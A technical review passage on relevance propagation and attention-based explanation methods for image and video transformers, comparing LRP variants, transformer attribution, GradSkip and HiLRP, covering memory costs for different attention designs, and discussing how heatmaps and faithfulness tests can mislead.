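The full LRP baseline's pixel ranking was close to random. A random order gives the same expected area in both removal tests, and this baseline's two areas differ by only 1.55 points, compared with 37.13 for transformer attribution. But the baseline used the rule for ReLU networks, which ignores negative inputs. As described earlier, CP-LRP with the gamma rule later did much better than a gradient-weighted rollout on the same type of model. The 2021 comparison is therefore evidence against one unsuitable rule, but little evidence against LRP with rules designed for transformers.

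### Which class the map explains

Chefer and colleagues ran the removal tests twice, once explaining the predicted class and once the true class. The two runs differ only for images the model misclassified, so the overall score can change only slightly, even for a strongly class-specific method. Transformer attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04 when it explained the true class. LRP propagated down to the pixels scored 41.94 and 41.93, and the version that stopped at the last attention layer scored 19.64 both times.

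This looks like the loss of class information that positive-only rules cause in convolutional networks. To reach even the last attention layer, relevance must pass back through the classifier, the two layers of an MLP and an output matrix. These are all fully connected within a token, and fully connected layers lose class information fastest. The gradients therefore probably supply most of the class information in transformer attribution.

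When the model classified film reviews, the maps for the two classes also differed. For example, its vocabulary splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", which supported opposite classes. LRP at the last attention layer highlighted positive and negative words together. Chefer and colleagues point out that this raised its agreement with human annotations, because the annotators had marked complete sentences. A map can therefore score higher on this measure because it fails to separate the classes.

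A more direct comparison suggests weaker class specificity. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, compared the map for each image's predicted class with the map for the runner-up, using 800 ImageNet images from 200 classes. On their scale, rollout scores 0 because its map is the same for every class. Transformer attribution scored 0.027 on ViT-Base, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.95 between the two maps, while Grad-CAM scored 0.262. Some overlap is legitimate because the runner-up is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog. But a map that ranks the patches almost identically for both classes can't explain much about why the model chose one over the other.

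Jo and colleagues also found that the method's advantage over rollout depends on the model. On ViT-Base, its deletion area was 0.309, compared with 0.397 for rollout (lower is better). On the larger ViT-L, rollout did better, with 0.564 compared with 0.609 for transformer attribution. Grad-CAM beat both methods on both models, with 0.248 on ViT-Base and 0.383 on ViT-L, although it had been one of the weakest baselines in Chefer and colleagues' 2021 evaluation. They had applied Grad-CAM to the class token's attention in the last layer, which may partly explain its poor result there.

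### Replacing relevance with raw attention weights

In a second paper from 2021, the same researchers removed LRP from the method. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use the attention weights themselves in place of their relevance:

$$\bar A_\ell = I + \frac1H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\nabla A_\ell^h \odot A_\ell^h\big)^+ .$$

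For a model with ordinary self-attention, the rest stays the same. They write the product over blocks as a running update, $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$, where $R$ starts as the identity matrix and $\bar A$ excludes the identity. This gives the same result.

The removal tests on ViT-Base hardly changed:

| Removal test on ViT-Base | With LRP relevance | With attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, predicted class (lower is better) | 17.03 | 17.32 |
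| Most relevant first, true class | 16.04 | 16.72 |
| Least relevant first, predicted class (higher is better) | 54.16 | 54.61 |
| Least relevant first, true class | 55.04 | 55.67 |

The LRP version did slightly better when the test removed the most relevant pixels first, and the simpler version did slightly better when it removed the least relevant first. On VisualBERT, a model that answers questions about images, the two were close when the test removed parts of the image. When it removed words, the simpler version did better in both orders. It scored 31.66 against 33.91 with the most relevant words removed first, where lower is better, and 52.79 against 49.68 with the least relevant removed first, where higher is better. Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary here. Their simpler version needs only a few hooks to record attention weights and gradients, while LRP needs special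 code for every layer.

The second paper also adds rules for cross-attention, in which one set of tokens attends to another. On DETR, an object detector that uses cross-attention, masks made from the simpler version had an average precision of 13.1%, compared with 7.2% for an adaptation of the original. That gap doesn't measure the effect of removing LRP, because the adaptation used only the last cross-attention map.

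The simplification gives up conservation even during the backward pass, and so loses its remaining connection to deep Taylor decomposition. It also no longer uses relevance that LRP has propagated through the later layers, although the gradient still accounts for their influence. But it avoids the problem with double negatives, because attention weights are never negative. In the two-token example, the products of gradient and weight are 1.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative product to zero removes the second token, as intended. Before that step, the products equal the relevances that CP-LRP gives the two tokens' values, scaled to the full class score.

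Like gradient times input, both versions give no relevance where the class score is flat.

*Emoception* and Elsharkawi and colleagues both apply the simpler version to video models, so their maps contain no LRP relevance. Papers that cite the same method can also differ in the details. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that generate text about images, describes a baseline that adds up the heads before it removes negative values. If two heads have the products 1 and −1 for the same pair of tokens, removing negative values first, as Chefer and colleagues do, gives an average of 0.5, while adding up the heads first gives 0. A paper that reports results for "Chefer's method" should therefore state which formula it used.

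### Keeping the negative values

Neither version can show evidence against a class. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, examined why researchers discard the negative values. They changed one step of the simpler method on ViT-Base, trying both the full signed gradient and its absolute value.

The full gradient gave clear results on pictures with two classes. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the map for one animal was positive on that animal and negative on the other. The positive-only version often gave some positive relevance to the other class's region. On pictures with a single object, the signed map did not cover the object properly. Cui and colleagues argue that all 1,000 classes then draw on the same region, so the gradient has no competing region to point towards. They got better maps by adding a second class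 to the picture. Maps made from absolute gradients covered the objects but did not distinguish the classes.

These comparisons rest largely on example images, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. They could still matter for video, because many action clips resemble the single-object case. For example, "pushing" and "pulling" depend on the same hand and the same object, so a signed map may have no separate region to mark as evidence against the chosen action.

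Keeping the signs also creates a problem in the product over blocks. If one block has an entry of −0.5 and the next has −0.4, the path through both receives +0.2, so two steps that each count against the class combine into support for it.

### A cheaper variant from 2026

In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation several methods need. One map for ViT-Base took 377.67 billion arithmetic operations with transformer attribution and 67.16 billion with AttnLRP, which also uses LRP. The extra computation therefore comes from the way transformer attribution uses LRP, since LRP itself can run with far fewer operations.

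Their own method, GradSkip, takes 69.39 billion. The "skip" in its name refers to skip connections, another term for residual connections. It makes one forward and one backward pass, then carries a relevance for each patch downward without applying LRP rules to the individual layers. At the top, each patch starts with relevance in proportion to the size of its activations times the size of their gradients. In each block, the method favours heads with large gradients and heads whose attention concentrates on few tokens, and combines them into one matrix $W_\ell$ whose rows sum to 1. It then divides relevance between attention and the residual connection:

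$$R_{\ell-1} = \beta_\ell\,W_\ell^{\top} R_\ell + (1-\beta_\ell)\,R_\ell, \qquad \beta_\ell = \frac{\sum |g_\ell\,O_\ell|}{\sum |g_\ell\,O_\ell| + \sum |g_\ell\,O_{\ell-1}|},$$

where $O_\ell$ is the output of block $\ell$, $g_\ell$ is the rescaled gradient there, and the sums run over all numbers in all patches.

Buratti and colleagues intend this formula to send most relevance through the residual connection when a block barely changes its tokens, but the formula as written doesn't do this. If a block leaves its tokens unchanged, $O_\ell$ equals $O_{\ell-1}$ and $\beta_\ell$ is one half, the same fixed share that rollout uses.

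The comparison used 5,000 ImageNet images. The faithfulness score in the table is the area under the insertion curve, where pixels are restored in order of relevance, minus the area under the deletion curve, where they are removed in the same order. Missing pixels are filled with the average colour. The last column gives the share of maps whose highest point fell on the object. MUTEX builds masks from the attention matrices and tests them on the model.

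| Method on ViT-Base | Operations per map (billions) | Faithfulness score | Highest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 69.39 | 0.45 | 86.8% |
| MUTEX | 1,002.55 | 0.43 | 86.1% |
| LRP with position relevance (Bakish and colleagues) | 68.21 | 0.32 | 61.4% |
| Transformer attribution | 377.67 | 0.29 | 76.8% |
| AttnLRP | 67.16 | 0.29 | 48.4% |
| CP-LRP | 67.18 | 0.26 | 58.2% |

GradSkip thus matched a method that needs over 14 times as much computation, and it did much better than the LRP variants with nearly the same amount of computation. Its lead over MUTEX is less certain. The faithfulness score fell from 0.45 to 0.38 when the threshold for removing weak heads rose from 0.25 to 0.5, and Buratti and colleagues chose the threshold on ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images. The LRP scores may depend just as much on settings, because the choice of rule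 for the linear layers strongly affected earlier results on this type of model.

GradSkip's total relevance stays the same from block to block, but again the method sets that total to 1. GradSkip uses the sizes of gradients but not their signs, so a patch that lowers the class score can receive as much relevance as one that raises it. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, discarding the signs made the maps insensitive to the class. However, GradSkip did follow the chosen class on SegFormer, a model that labels every pixel. Its overlap with the correct region was 0.371, compared with 0.147 for transformer attribution.

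SegFormer has no class token, and GradSkip ignores the class token in models that have one. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that this may discard useful information. Ignoring the class token also means that GradSkip cannot start at the output of the last block in a standard ViT. The classifier uses only the class token, so every patch has a gradient of zero at that output, and GradSkip's starting formula would divide zero by zero. The method has to take its first relevances from a point before the last attention step instead.

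## Carrying relevance through attention over space and time

In an image transformer, every token can attend to every other, so a single matrix per block describes how information moves between them. Many video transformers split attention into steps or restrict it to windows, and relevance must be propagated back through the same connections. The rules for individual layers stay the same, but their order and the memory they need depend on the design.

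### Joint attention and its memory cost

With joint attention, a video transformer works like an image transformer with a very long list of tokens, so LRP and transformer attribution both apply unchanged. The final step is to arrange the tokens' relevances by time as well as by row and column, which for ViViT means 16 time steps of 14 × 14 tokens.

The difficulty is memory. ViViT's attention weights, about 1.4 billion per clip, take up 5.7 GB at 32 bits each. Transformer attribution also needs a gradient and a relevance for every weight, and storing all three would take 17 GB. Doubling the number of frames quadruples these figures. Bertasius and colleagues ran out of memory when they used joint attention in TimeSformer with 32 frames. TimeSformer doesn't merge frames into tubelets, so 32 frames produce 6,273 tokens, and the attention weights alone would fill 22.7 GB.

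Much of this storage is avoidable. The map needs only the class token's row $r$ of the combined matrix, which starts as 1 for the class token and 0 for everything else. From the last block down to the first, the update is

$$r \leftarrow r + r\,\bar A_\ell ,$$

where $\bar A_\ell$ is the block's map without the identity matrix. The backward pass reaches the blocks in the same order, so a program can use each block's matrix and then delete it. CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed, needs even less. It keeps one relevance for each number in each token, 2.4 million in all, which take up just under 10 MB. Both methods still need the attention weights from the forward pass, but a program can recompute them block by block at the cost of roughly one more forward pass. Engineers often do this when they train large models.

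*Emoception* ran into the memory problem with a ViViT model that takes six-second clips of a video game as input. The model predicts whether the player's arousal rises, falls or stays the same from the first three seconds to the last three. LRP-based methods caused out-of-memory errors, so the study used raw attention weights in place of LRP relevance. Yet it had fine-tuned all of the model's layers on an NVIDIA A100 card with four clips at a time, and fine-tuning also requires a backward pass. If the explanations ran on similar hardware, the errors probably came from the LRP software rather than LRP itself.

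The method in *Emoception* resembles the simpler method of Chefer and colleagues, but it averages the attention weights and the gradients over the heads before multiplying them. This can erase a connection that one head uses strongly. Suppose two heads give the same pair of tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, with gradients of 1 and −1. Chefer and colleagues multiply first, set the negative product to zero and then average, which gives 0.45. In *Emoception* the average gradient is zero, so the result is zero.

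The maps still did well in a removal test on a racing game. The test blanked out tubelets in order of relevance and measured the area under the model's confidence curve.

| Method on ViViT | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *Emoception* | 24.0 | 93.9 |
| Attention rollout | 47.0 | 86.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5 | 87.9 |
| Grad-SAM | 49.8 | 84.7 |

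Grad-SAM uses the same attention weights and gradients but averages the blocks' maps instead of multiplying them. The large gap suggests that how heads and blocks are combined matters a great deal. The study reports that its method also came first on the other eight games. But the comparison didn't include an LRP map, so it can't show whether replacing LRP made the maps better or worse.

### Divided attention

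With divided attention, each TimeSformer block has a small temporal map for every spatial position and a spatial map for every frame. For an 8-frame clip, the attention weights of all blocks take about 0.19 GB, compared with 1.4 GB for joint attention.

To combine the two sets of maps, one writes both as matrices over all tokens. In $M^{\text{time}}$, the entry for two tokens comes from the temporal map if they share a position, and is zero otherwise. In $M^{\text{space}}$, it comes from the spatial map if they share a frame. The entries can be attention weights, gradient-weighted weights or whatever else the method uses. TimeSformer attends over time first and has a residual connection around each step, so the matrix for the whole block is

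$$B = (I + M^{\text{space}})(I + M^{\text{time}}) = I + M^{\text{space}} + M^{\text{time}} + M^{\text{space}}M^{\text{time}} .$$

In a small example, a clip has two frames with two patches each, $a$ and $b$, and the model reads its prediction from $a$ in frame 1. In the temporal step, $a$ in frame 1 draws 0.4 from $a$ in frame 2, and $b$ in frame 1 draws 0.6 from $b$ in frame 2. In the spatial step, $a$ draws from $b$ in the same frame, 0.5 in frame 1 and 0.2 in frame 2. All other entries are zero. The first row of the table is the map for this block, and the other rows use the same numbers with a different arrangement.

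| Arrangement | $a$, frame 1 | $b$, frame 1 | $a$, frame 2 | $b$, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, then space | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Space, then time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Time, then space, with one residual connection around both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Half the heads over space, half over time | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |

Patch $b$ in frame 2 shares neither a frame nor a position with the token that the model reads. Its information moves first to $b$ in frame 1 and then to $a$, so its relevance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In ViViT's factorised self-attention, which attends over space first, the information moves through $a$ in frame 2 instead, and the relevance is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Software that multiplies the two maps in the wrong order therefore produces a different map without an error message.

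The third row shows why each step needs its own identity matrix. If the whole block uses only one, the two patches that contribute directly, one through space and one through time, disappear from the map.

The last row describes factorised dot-product attention, a fourth ViViT design from Arnab and colleagues. Its spatial and temporal heads run in parallel, so information from $b$ in frame 2 needs at least two blocks to reach $a$ in frame 1.

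LRP doesn't need the combined matrix, because it handles the spatial and temporal steps one after the other. Suppose patch $a$ in frame 1 has a relevance of 1, and spatial attention to patch $b$ supplied 40% of its value. Then $a$ keeps 0.6 and $b$ receives 0.4. In the temporal step below, suppose a quarter of $a$'s value and half of $b$'s came from their counterparts in frame 2. Then $a$ and $b$ keep 0.45 and 0.2, and their counterparts receive 0.15 and 0.2, so the total is still 1.

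The number of attention steps matters more with AttnLRP, because the values receive only half of the relevance at each step. If content moves across time and space in two separate steps within a block, a quarter of the relevance passes through the values, compared with half if joint attention moves it in one step. Some of the remaining relevance returns through the queries and keys, but two models that use the same evidence can still get different maps.

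The class token needs separate treatment because it belongs to no frame or position. In Bertasius and colleagues' formulas, every patch can attend to it in both steps. A program may instead give each frame a copy of the class token during spatial attention and average the copies afterwards. Each copy's attention weights sum to one, so every frame then has the same total weight in the class token's row, apart from the weight the token gives itself. Any differences between frames in a map made from attention weights alone would then have to come from the temporal maps. Arnab and colleagues left the class token out of their factorised self-attention to avoid such ambiguities.

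### Adding time to a per-frame method

Elsharkawi and colleagues study soccer models, two of which, MatchVision and SoccerMaster, alternate between spatial and temporal attention over 30 frames, one per second. Their method, Chefer-T, starts from the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer and colleagues and keeps spatial and temporal relevance separate until the end.

For each frame $t$, it combines the spatial maps of all blocks into one map $H_t$. For each position $p$, it combines the temporal maps into a matrix $R_p$, which starts as the identity matrix. It then averages these matrices over all $N$ positions and all $F$ receiving frames to get one weight per frame:

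$$w_t = \frac{1}{NF}\sum_{p}\sum_{t'} R_p[t',t], \qquad \hat H_t = \mathrm{MinMax}(H_t)\cdot\frac{w_t}{\max_{t'} w_{t'}} .$$

MinMax stretches each frame's map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

Suppose the model from the earlier example now draws equally on all four tokens. The combined matrix for time, then space, gives $a$ and $b$ values of 0.25 and 0.375 in frame 1 and 0.35 and 0.525 in frame 2. Chefer-T gives them 0 and 0.67 in frame 1 and 0 and 1 in frame 2. Both rank frame 2 above frame 1, but Chefer-T reduces $a$ in frame 2 from two thirds of the highest value to zero because it is the weaker patch in its frame. Because Chefer-T averages over positions, its map also can't show that a player matters early in the clip and a ball matters late, unless the spatial maps already differ in that way.

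To evaluate timing, Elsharkawi and colleagues compared the frames that a map marks as important with the frames where annotators had drawn a box. The score is the number of frames in both sets divided by the number in either. Counting all types of cue, MatchVision scored 15.3% and SoccerMaster 15.4%. SigLIP, a general image model without temporal attention, scored 28.7% with the per-frame method. For the two soccer models, Chefer-T scored only slightly higher than the per-frame method. Elsharkawi and colleagues conclude that temporal attention carries little information about where the event is, and that specialised training had taught the models to rely on broadcast shortcuts.

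There are good reasons to doubt this. SigLIP classified only 7.5% of the clips correctly, about what random guessing among 13 classes would achieve, so its maps can hardly show that it used the evidence well. The annotators found cues in 2,209 of the roughly 6,000 frames, so a map that marked every frame would score about 37%, more than any of the models.

The score also depends on how spread out each frame's map is, and can penalise the frames where the model locates the event best. A frame counts as important if its average relevance is more than half that of the highest frame, and MinMax gives every frame the same peak before the temporal weight is applied. Suppose a map highlights only the referee's card, covering 4 of 196 patches, in one frame and half the picture in another. The averages are 0.02 and 0.5, so the first frame doesn't count as important even if it has twice the temporal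 weight.

The small gain from temporal attention may have a similar explanation. Each $R_p$ starts as the identity matrix, which gives every frame the same starting weight. If temporal attention adds at most 5% to that weight, every frame's weight is between 0.95 and 1 after rescaling, and Chefer-T is almost identical to the per-frame method. This could happen even if the model relied heavily on temporal attention, because gradient-weighted entries are often small. Removing the identity matrix before averaging would show whether temporal attention gives some frames more weight than others.

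### Factorised encoders

In ViViT's factorised encoder, the second transformer receives only a summary vector for each time step. The simplest way to explain the whole model is to chain two maps. If the second transformer gives time step $t$ a weight of $w_t$, and the first gives patch $p$ in that time step a share of $r_{p,t}$, the patch's relevance is

$$R_{p,t} = w_t\, r_{p,t} .$$

The chained map leaves out which part of the summary mattered. Suppose a summary has two numbers, one from a patch with a hand and one from a patch with a table, and the second transformer gives them relevances of 3 and −2. LRP sends 3 to the hand and −2 to the table. The chained map uses only the total, 1. If the first transformer attended equally to both patches, each gets 0.5, and the table seems to support the class.

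With gradient-weighted maps, chaining also counts the second transformer's influence twice, just as multiplying across blocks does in transformer attribution.

The factorised encoder is the easiest design for full LRP. With 12 blocks in the first transformer and 16 time steps, its attention weights take about 0.36 GB, roughly a sixteenth of the memory joint attention uses. The time steps don't interact until the second transformer, so once LRP has reached the summaries, it can process each time step separately.

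### Windowed attention and merged tokens

Combined matrices are poorly suited to windowed models such as Video Swin Transformer. The first stage has 50,176 tokens, so a full token-by-token matrix would take 10 GB per block, and nearly all of its entries would be zero. The model also merges tokens between stages, so matrices from different stages differ in size, and it has no class token whose row could serve as the relevance map.

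LRP avoids the large matrix because it uses only the connections that exist. *HiLRP* adds the missing rules for image transformers with windows and several resolutions. Cutting the image into windows and shifting them only reorders the tokens, so each token's relevance returns to its original position. Inside a window, *HiLRP* holds the attention weights fixed. In one of its experiments, this kept 82% of the total relevance, compared with 29% when relevance also passed through the softmax, as in AttnLRP. However, passing relevance through the softmax located objects better on the plain image transformer ViT-B.

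Undoing the shift matters more in video than in images. In the first stage of Video Swin Transformer, the windows shift by 4 tokens in time and 3 in each spatial direction. If custom code did not reverse this shift, relevance would be displaced by 8 frames and by 12 pixels in each spatial direction. Automatic differentiation reverses shifts by itself, so this error is a risk in hand-written backward passes.

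Patch merging joins four neighbouring tokens end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. This is an ordinary linear layer, so *HiLRP* derives its rule from z-plus. With $a_p$ for the numbers in the four tokens and $W_{op}$ for the weights, the relevance $R_o$ of the merged token's numbers passes back as

$$R_p = \sum_o \frac{a_p W_{op}^+}{\sum_{p'} a_{p'} W_{op'}^+ + \epsilon}\, R_o .$$

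In practice, *HiLRP* uses the gamma rule here. Both versions have the gamma rule's usual problem with negative inputs. If two inputs are 2 and −1.9 and both weights are 1, the denominator is 0.1, and z-plus splits a relevance of 1 into 20 and −19, which conserves relevance but makes the map useless.

*HiLRP* also compares these rules with a naive extension of AttnLRP that uses ordinary gradients wherever a rule is missing. In the table, "Total" is the sum of the pixels' relevance divided by the class score, so 1 means exact conservation. "Hits" is the share of 100 images in which the most relevant pixel fell on the object.

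| Image model | Naive total | Naive hits | *HiLRP* total | *HiLRP* hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (shifted windows) | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2 (reduced keys and values) | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 (attention without softmax) | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (attention without softmax) | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S (local and global attention) | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

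The naive maps still highlight the object most of the time, even when their total relevance is zero or three times too large. On Swin-B they do slightly better than *HiLRP*, so a localisation test can't show that the backward pass is broken. The test is also too easy on these images because most objects are large and central. A fixed bright spot in the middle of the frame beat most real methods on two related localisation scores.

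*HiLRP*'s own totals are far from 1. The paper proves conservation for tokens and attributes the loss at the pixels to the gamma rule in the patch embedding and the early convolutions. A map that accounts for only 13% of the score is hard to interpret as showing how that score divides among the pixels, so for these models it may be better to stop propagating relevance at the tokens.

Faithfulness Correlation is a common score that measures whether masking regions with high relevance changes the output more. Across 118 combinations of model and method, the average score stayed between −0.07 and 0.09, while the scores of individual images typically varied by 0.23. The paper calls the score noise and explains that masking barely affects these robust models. An average over 100 images is about ten times as stable as a single image's score, so a few of the differences may be real, but they are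 too small to rank the methods. The finding applies only to this score and these models, and other removal tests clearly separated methods on plain image transformers.

*HiLRP* compares its maps with estimated Shapley values for segments of the image. On a small Swin model, the rank correlation was 0.53, about the same as Grad-CAM's 0.52 and well above integrated gradients' 0.19. The same rules should cover windows that extend over time, because the operations are the same, but the paper tests them only on images.

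### How much full LRP exists for video transformers

Very little work has applied LRP to video transformers, and no published study appears to run LRP with rules for transformers from a video transformer's class score to its pixels and then test the maps. In 2024, *STAA* described explaining video transformers as unexplored. Its method works without LRP, as do *Emoception* and Chefer-T. Elsharkawi and colleagues took the idea of a temporal matrix for each position from a deepfake detector, whose designers had used relevance propagation to visualise spatial and temporal regions separately.

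The closest case of LRP on a windowed space-time design comes from weather forecasting. Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, applied it to Aurora, a model built on a three-dimensional Swin transformer whose third attention dimension is height in the atmosphere, not time. They used the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0.25$ for linear layers, passed relevance through normalisation unchanged and wrote an explicit inverse for the window shifts. At residual connections, they split relevance equally instead of by contribution.

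A weather forecast has no class score, so the explanation started from the activations in the middle of the network, with everything outside Europe set to zero. For the Great Storm of 1987, the surface relevance concentrated on the head of the cyclone and its fronts. Masking the most relevant 1% of pixels changed the pressure forecast for Europe 3.31 times as much as masking random pixels.

This shows that LRP can run on such a model, but it is weak evidence that the map is faithful. The test covers only one storm. The random pixels also came from a larger area that included much of the Atlantic, and about 60% of that area lies outside the region whose forecast was used to judge the result. A map that simply marked pixels in Europe might also have beaten the random choice.

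The best-tested LRP variant for video runs on VideoMamba, a state-space model. Trędowicz and colleagues give memory as a reason to avoid it, because the backward pass has to store activations from every layer. Their method, READ, adds up each block's contribution during the forward pass and then discards the block's data, so its extra memory doesn't grow with depth. This works because the state that VideoMamba's classifier uses is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens once the input has fixed the coefficients. A single attention step in a transformer computes a similar sum, but later blocks mix the results again.

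### From tokens to heatmaps

Most methods end with one number per token, and the software then turns these numbers into a picture for every frame. This step can change what a viewer concludes as much as the choice of propagation rule can.

With tubelets, the usual solution is to copy each time step's map to all of its frames, as *Emoception* does. If a two-frame tubelet has a relevance of 1, copying assigns 1 to both frames, which doubles the total. Giving each frame 0.5 preserves the total but still assumes that both frames mattered equally. This assumption can be badly wrong in ViViT. One of Arnab and colleagues' initialization methods copies an image model's filter into a single frame of each tubelet and sets the weights for the other frames to zero. Training can change these weights but doesn't necessarily make them equal. Propagating relevance down to the pixels avoids the assumption,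 and comparing the size of the weights for each frame is a quick way to check it.

Copying a relevance map onto unsampled frames is riskier. If the software copies one of TimeSformer's maps onto the 31 frames the model skips, the highlight stays in place while the player runs out of it. Viewers may then think the model relied on the background. It is safer to show only the frames the model received, with the same crop.

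Enlarging a 14 × 14 map usually involves bilinear interpolation, which blends values smoothly between the centres of neighbouring patches. If a patch with a relevance of 1 lies next to one with 0, the colour fades over 16 pixels, and part of the second patch appears relevant. If the second patch has −1 instead, the colour passes through zero at the border, so the area where strong positive and negative relevance meet looks neutral. The smooth outline often resembles that of an object, although the map has no information at that scale. Drawing the patches as plain squares looks worse but doesn't suggest false precision. Interpolating between time steps can similarly make relevance seem to move gradually when the model produced two separate maps.

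The colour scale affects the comparison between frames. Suppose two patches have relevances of 8 and 4 in the first frame and 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. Dividing by the highest value in the clip leaves the second frame almost blank, while dividing by the highest value in each frame makes the two frames look identical, although the first has 40 times as much relevance. *MOOSE* (2025) gives a procedure for drawing ViViT's attention that normalises each time step separately before enlarging it. The resulting heatmap can show where the attention went within a time step, but not which time step received the most. Elsharkawi and colleagues scale each frame first and multiply by the temporal weight afterwards. This restores a difference between frames, but it reflects only the temporal weights, because the scaling has already removed differences in the size of the spatial relevance.

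When the whole clip shares a single colour scale, one token with a relevance of 100 can make everything below 5 invisible. Capping the scale at the 99th percentile helps, but in ViViT it gives the top 31 tokens the same colour.

Signed maps need a scale with zero in the middle. If three patches have relevances of 3, 0 and −1, min-max scaling turns them into 1, 0.25 and 0. The patch that doesn't matter now looks like weak evidence for the class, and the patch that counts against the class looks irrelevant. Dividing by the largest absolute value gives 1, 0 and −0.33 instead.

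For most purposes, one scale per clip and a separate chart of each frame's unscaled total relevance work best. Trędowicz and colleagues also divide each frame's average relevance by the square root of how much could have reached the classifier from that frame, regardless of its content. This reduces the advantage of frames close to the readout, but the sum of the adjusted values no longer has a specific meaning.

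The choice of frames to print can also mislead. Trędowicz and colleagues illustrate READ with eight frames of someone opening a champagne bottle, selected by READ's own relevance. The map stays on the bottle in all eight, but readers can't tell what it highlights in the frames that scored low. Evenly spaced frames would be fairer. Maps comparing two classes, such as "pushing" and "pulling", should also share the same scale, since separate scales can make a faint map look as intense as a strong one.

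## Testing whether the maps are faithful on video

Two maps of the same clip can both look sensible but assign the most relevance to different frames. Choosing between them requires evidence beyond a viewer's judgment, such as the model's score on an altered clip. Researchers mostly use four kinds of test, and all of them are harder to interpret on video.

### The tests

A deletion test removes regions (patches, tubelets or whole frames) from most to least relevant. An insertion test starts from an empty clip and restores them in the same order. Write $T_k$ for the $k$ most relevant regions and $S(A)$ for the model's output when only the regions in $A$ are visible. Over $K$ steps, the areas under the two curves are

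$$\text{deletion} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} S(\text{all} \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} S(T_k).$$

A good map has a low deletion area and a high insertion area, and many papers report the gap between them. Some also run a test that removes the least relevant regions first. Trędowicz and colleagues point out that this leaves the same regions visible as insertion does at the complementary step, so it adds no new evidence. Test names also vary, and Wróbel and colleagues' "pixel deletion" test removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher score is better.

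Both curves depend only on how a map ranks the regions. Maps that give three regions relevances of (5, 4, 1) and (100, 2, 1) produce the same curves, so these tests can't check whether LRP has divided the score in the right proportions.

Correlation with leave-one-out scores uses the sizes of the relevance scores. It can expose wrong signs and regions that have high relevance but no effect when removed alone. It misses effects that depend on several regions together. Faithfulness Correlation makes the same comparison using random groups of pixels.

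Shapley values account for groups systematically. A region's value is its average effect over all subsets of the other regions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \not\ni i} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[S(A\cup\{i\}) - S(A)\big].$$

The weights come from adding the $n$ regions one at a time in random order. The Shapley values sum to the score of the full clip minus the score of an empty one, so they divide up a score much as LRP does. But they depend on what counts as an empty clip, and most of the subsets are patchworks that the model never saw in training. They are also only one reasonable way to divide a score, so disagreement with them doesn't prove a map wrong. Going through every subset is feasible for eight frames (256 subsets) or ViViT's 16 time steps (65,536), but not for the 1,568 patches of a TimeSformer clip.

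Localisation tests compare the map with annotated objects or moments. The pointing game checks whether the most relevant point falls inside the object's box, and energy scores measure how much of the total relevance falls inside it. These tests don't alter the clip, but they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, as with the soccer annotations discussed earlier. *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows two Grad-CAM maps of Video Swin Transformer for "playing tennis". One follows the moving rackets, and the other highlights the court but not the players. The paper presents the second map as a limitation of the method, but the map could also correctly show that the model recognises tennis by the court.

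### Frames that repeat each other

Neighbouring frames are often almost identical, which raises the same problem as the gesture repeated in two frames in the first section. For a model that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, both leave-one-out scores are 0 because removing either frame leaves the output at 1. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because whichever frame is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

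Deletion eventually removes both frames of a repeated pair, and insertion eventually restores both, but repetition can make the two tests favour different maps. Suppose the score is $3\max(x_1,x_2) + x_3$, which equals 4 when all three inputs are 1. Frames 1 and 2 repeat each other, while frame 3 holds weaker, separate evidence. The leave-one-out scores are (0, 0, 1) and the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 1).

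| Order of frames | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (leave-one-out) | 3, 3, 0 | 2.00 | 1, 4, 4 | 3.00 |
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 4, 1, 0 | 1.67 | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 2.33 | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 |

The best deletion order removes both copies of the same evidence first, while the best insertion order restores one copy and then adds new evidence. No single ranking is best on both tests, so a method that does well on one and badly on the other isn't necessarily inconsistent.

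The result also depends on when the test stops. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), which explains models that generate text about images, measures only the first 10%, 20% and 30% of removals, because larger masks make the input too unnatural. That is a good reason to stop early on images, but on repetitive clips a short test has its own bias. In the example, the leave-one-out order looks best after one removal but does worse than the Shapley order over the full curve.

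*Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) computes Shapley values for frames on Something-Something V2. It explains two models that combine features from separate frames: TSN, which averages the frames' predictions, and TRN, which learns relations between frames. Neither is a transformer. To avoid filling in missing frames, Price and Damen trained versions of the final module for every length from one to eight frames, so a shorter sequence was a normal input.

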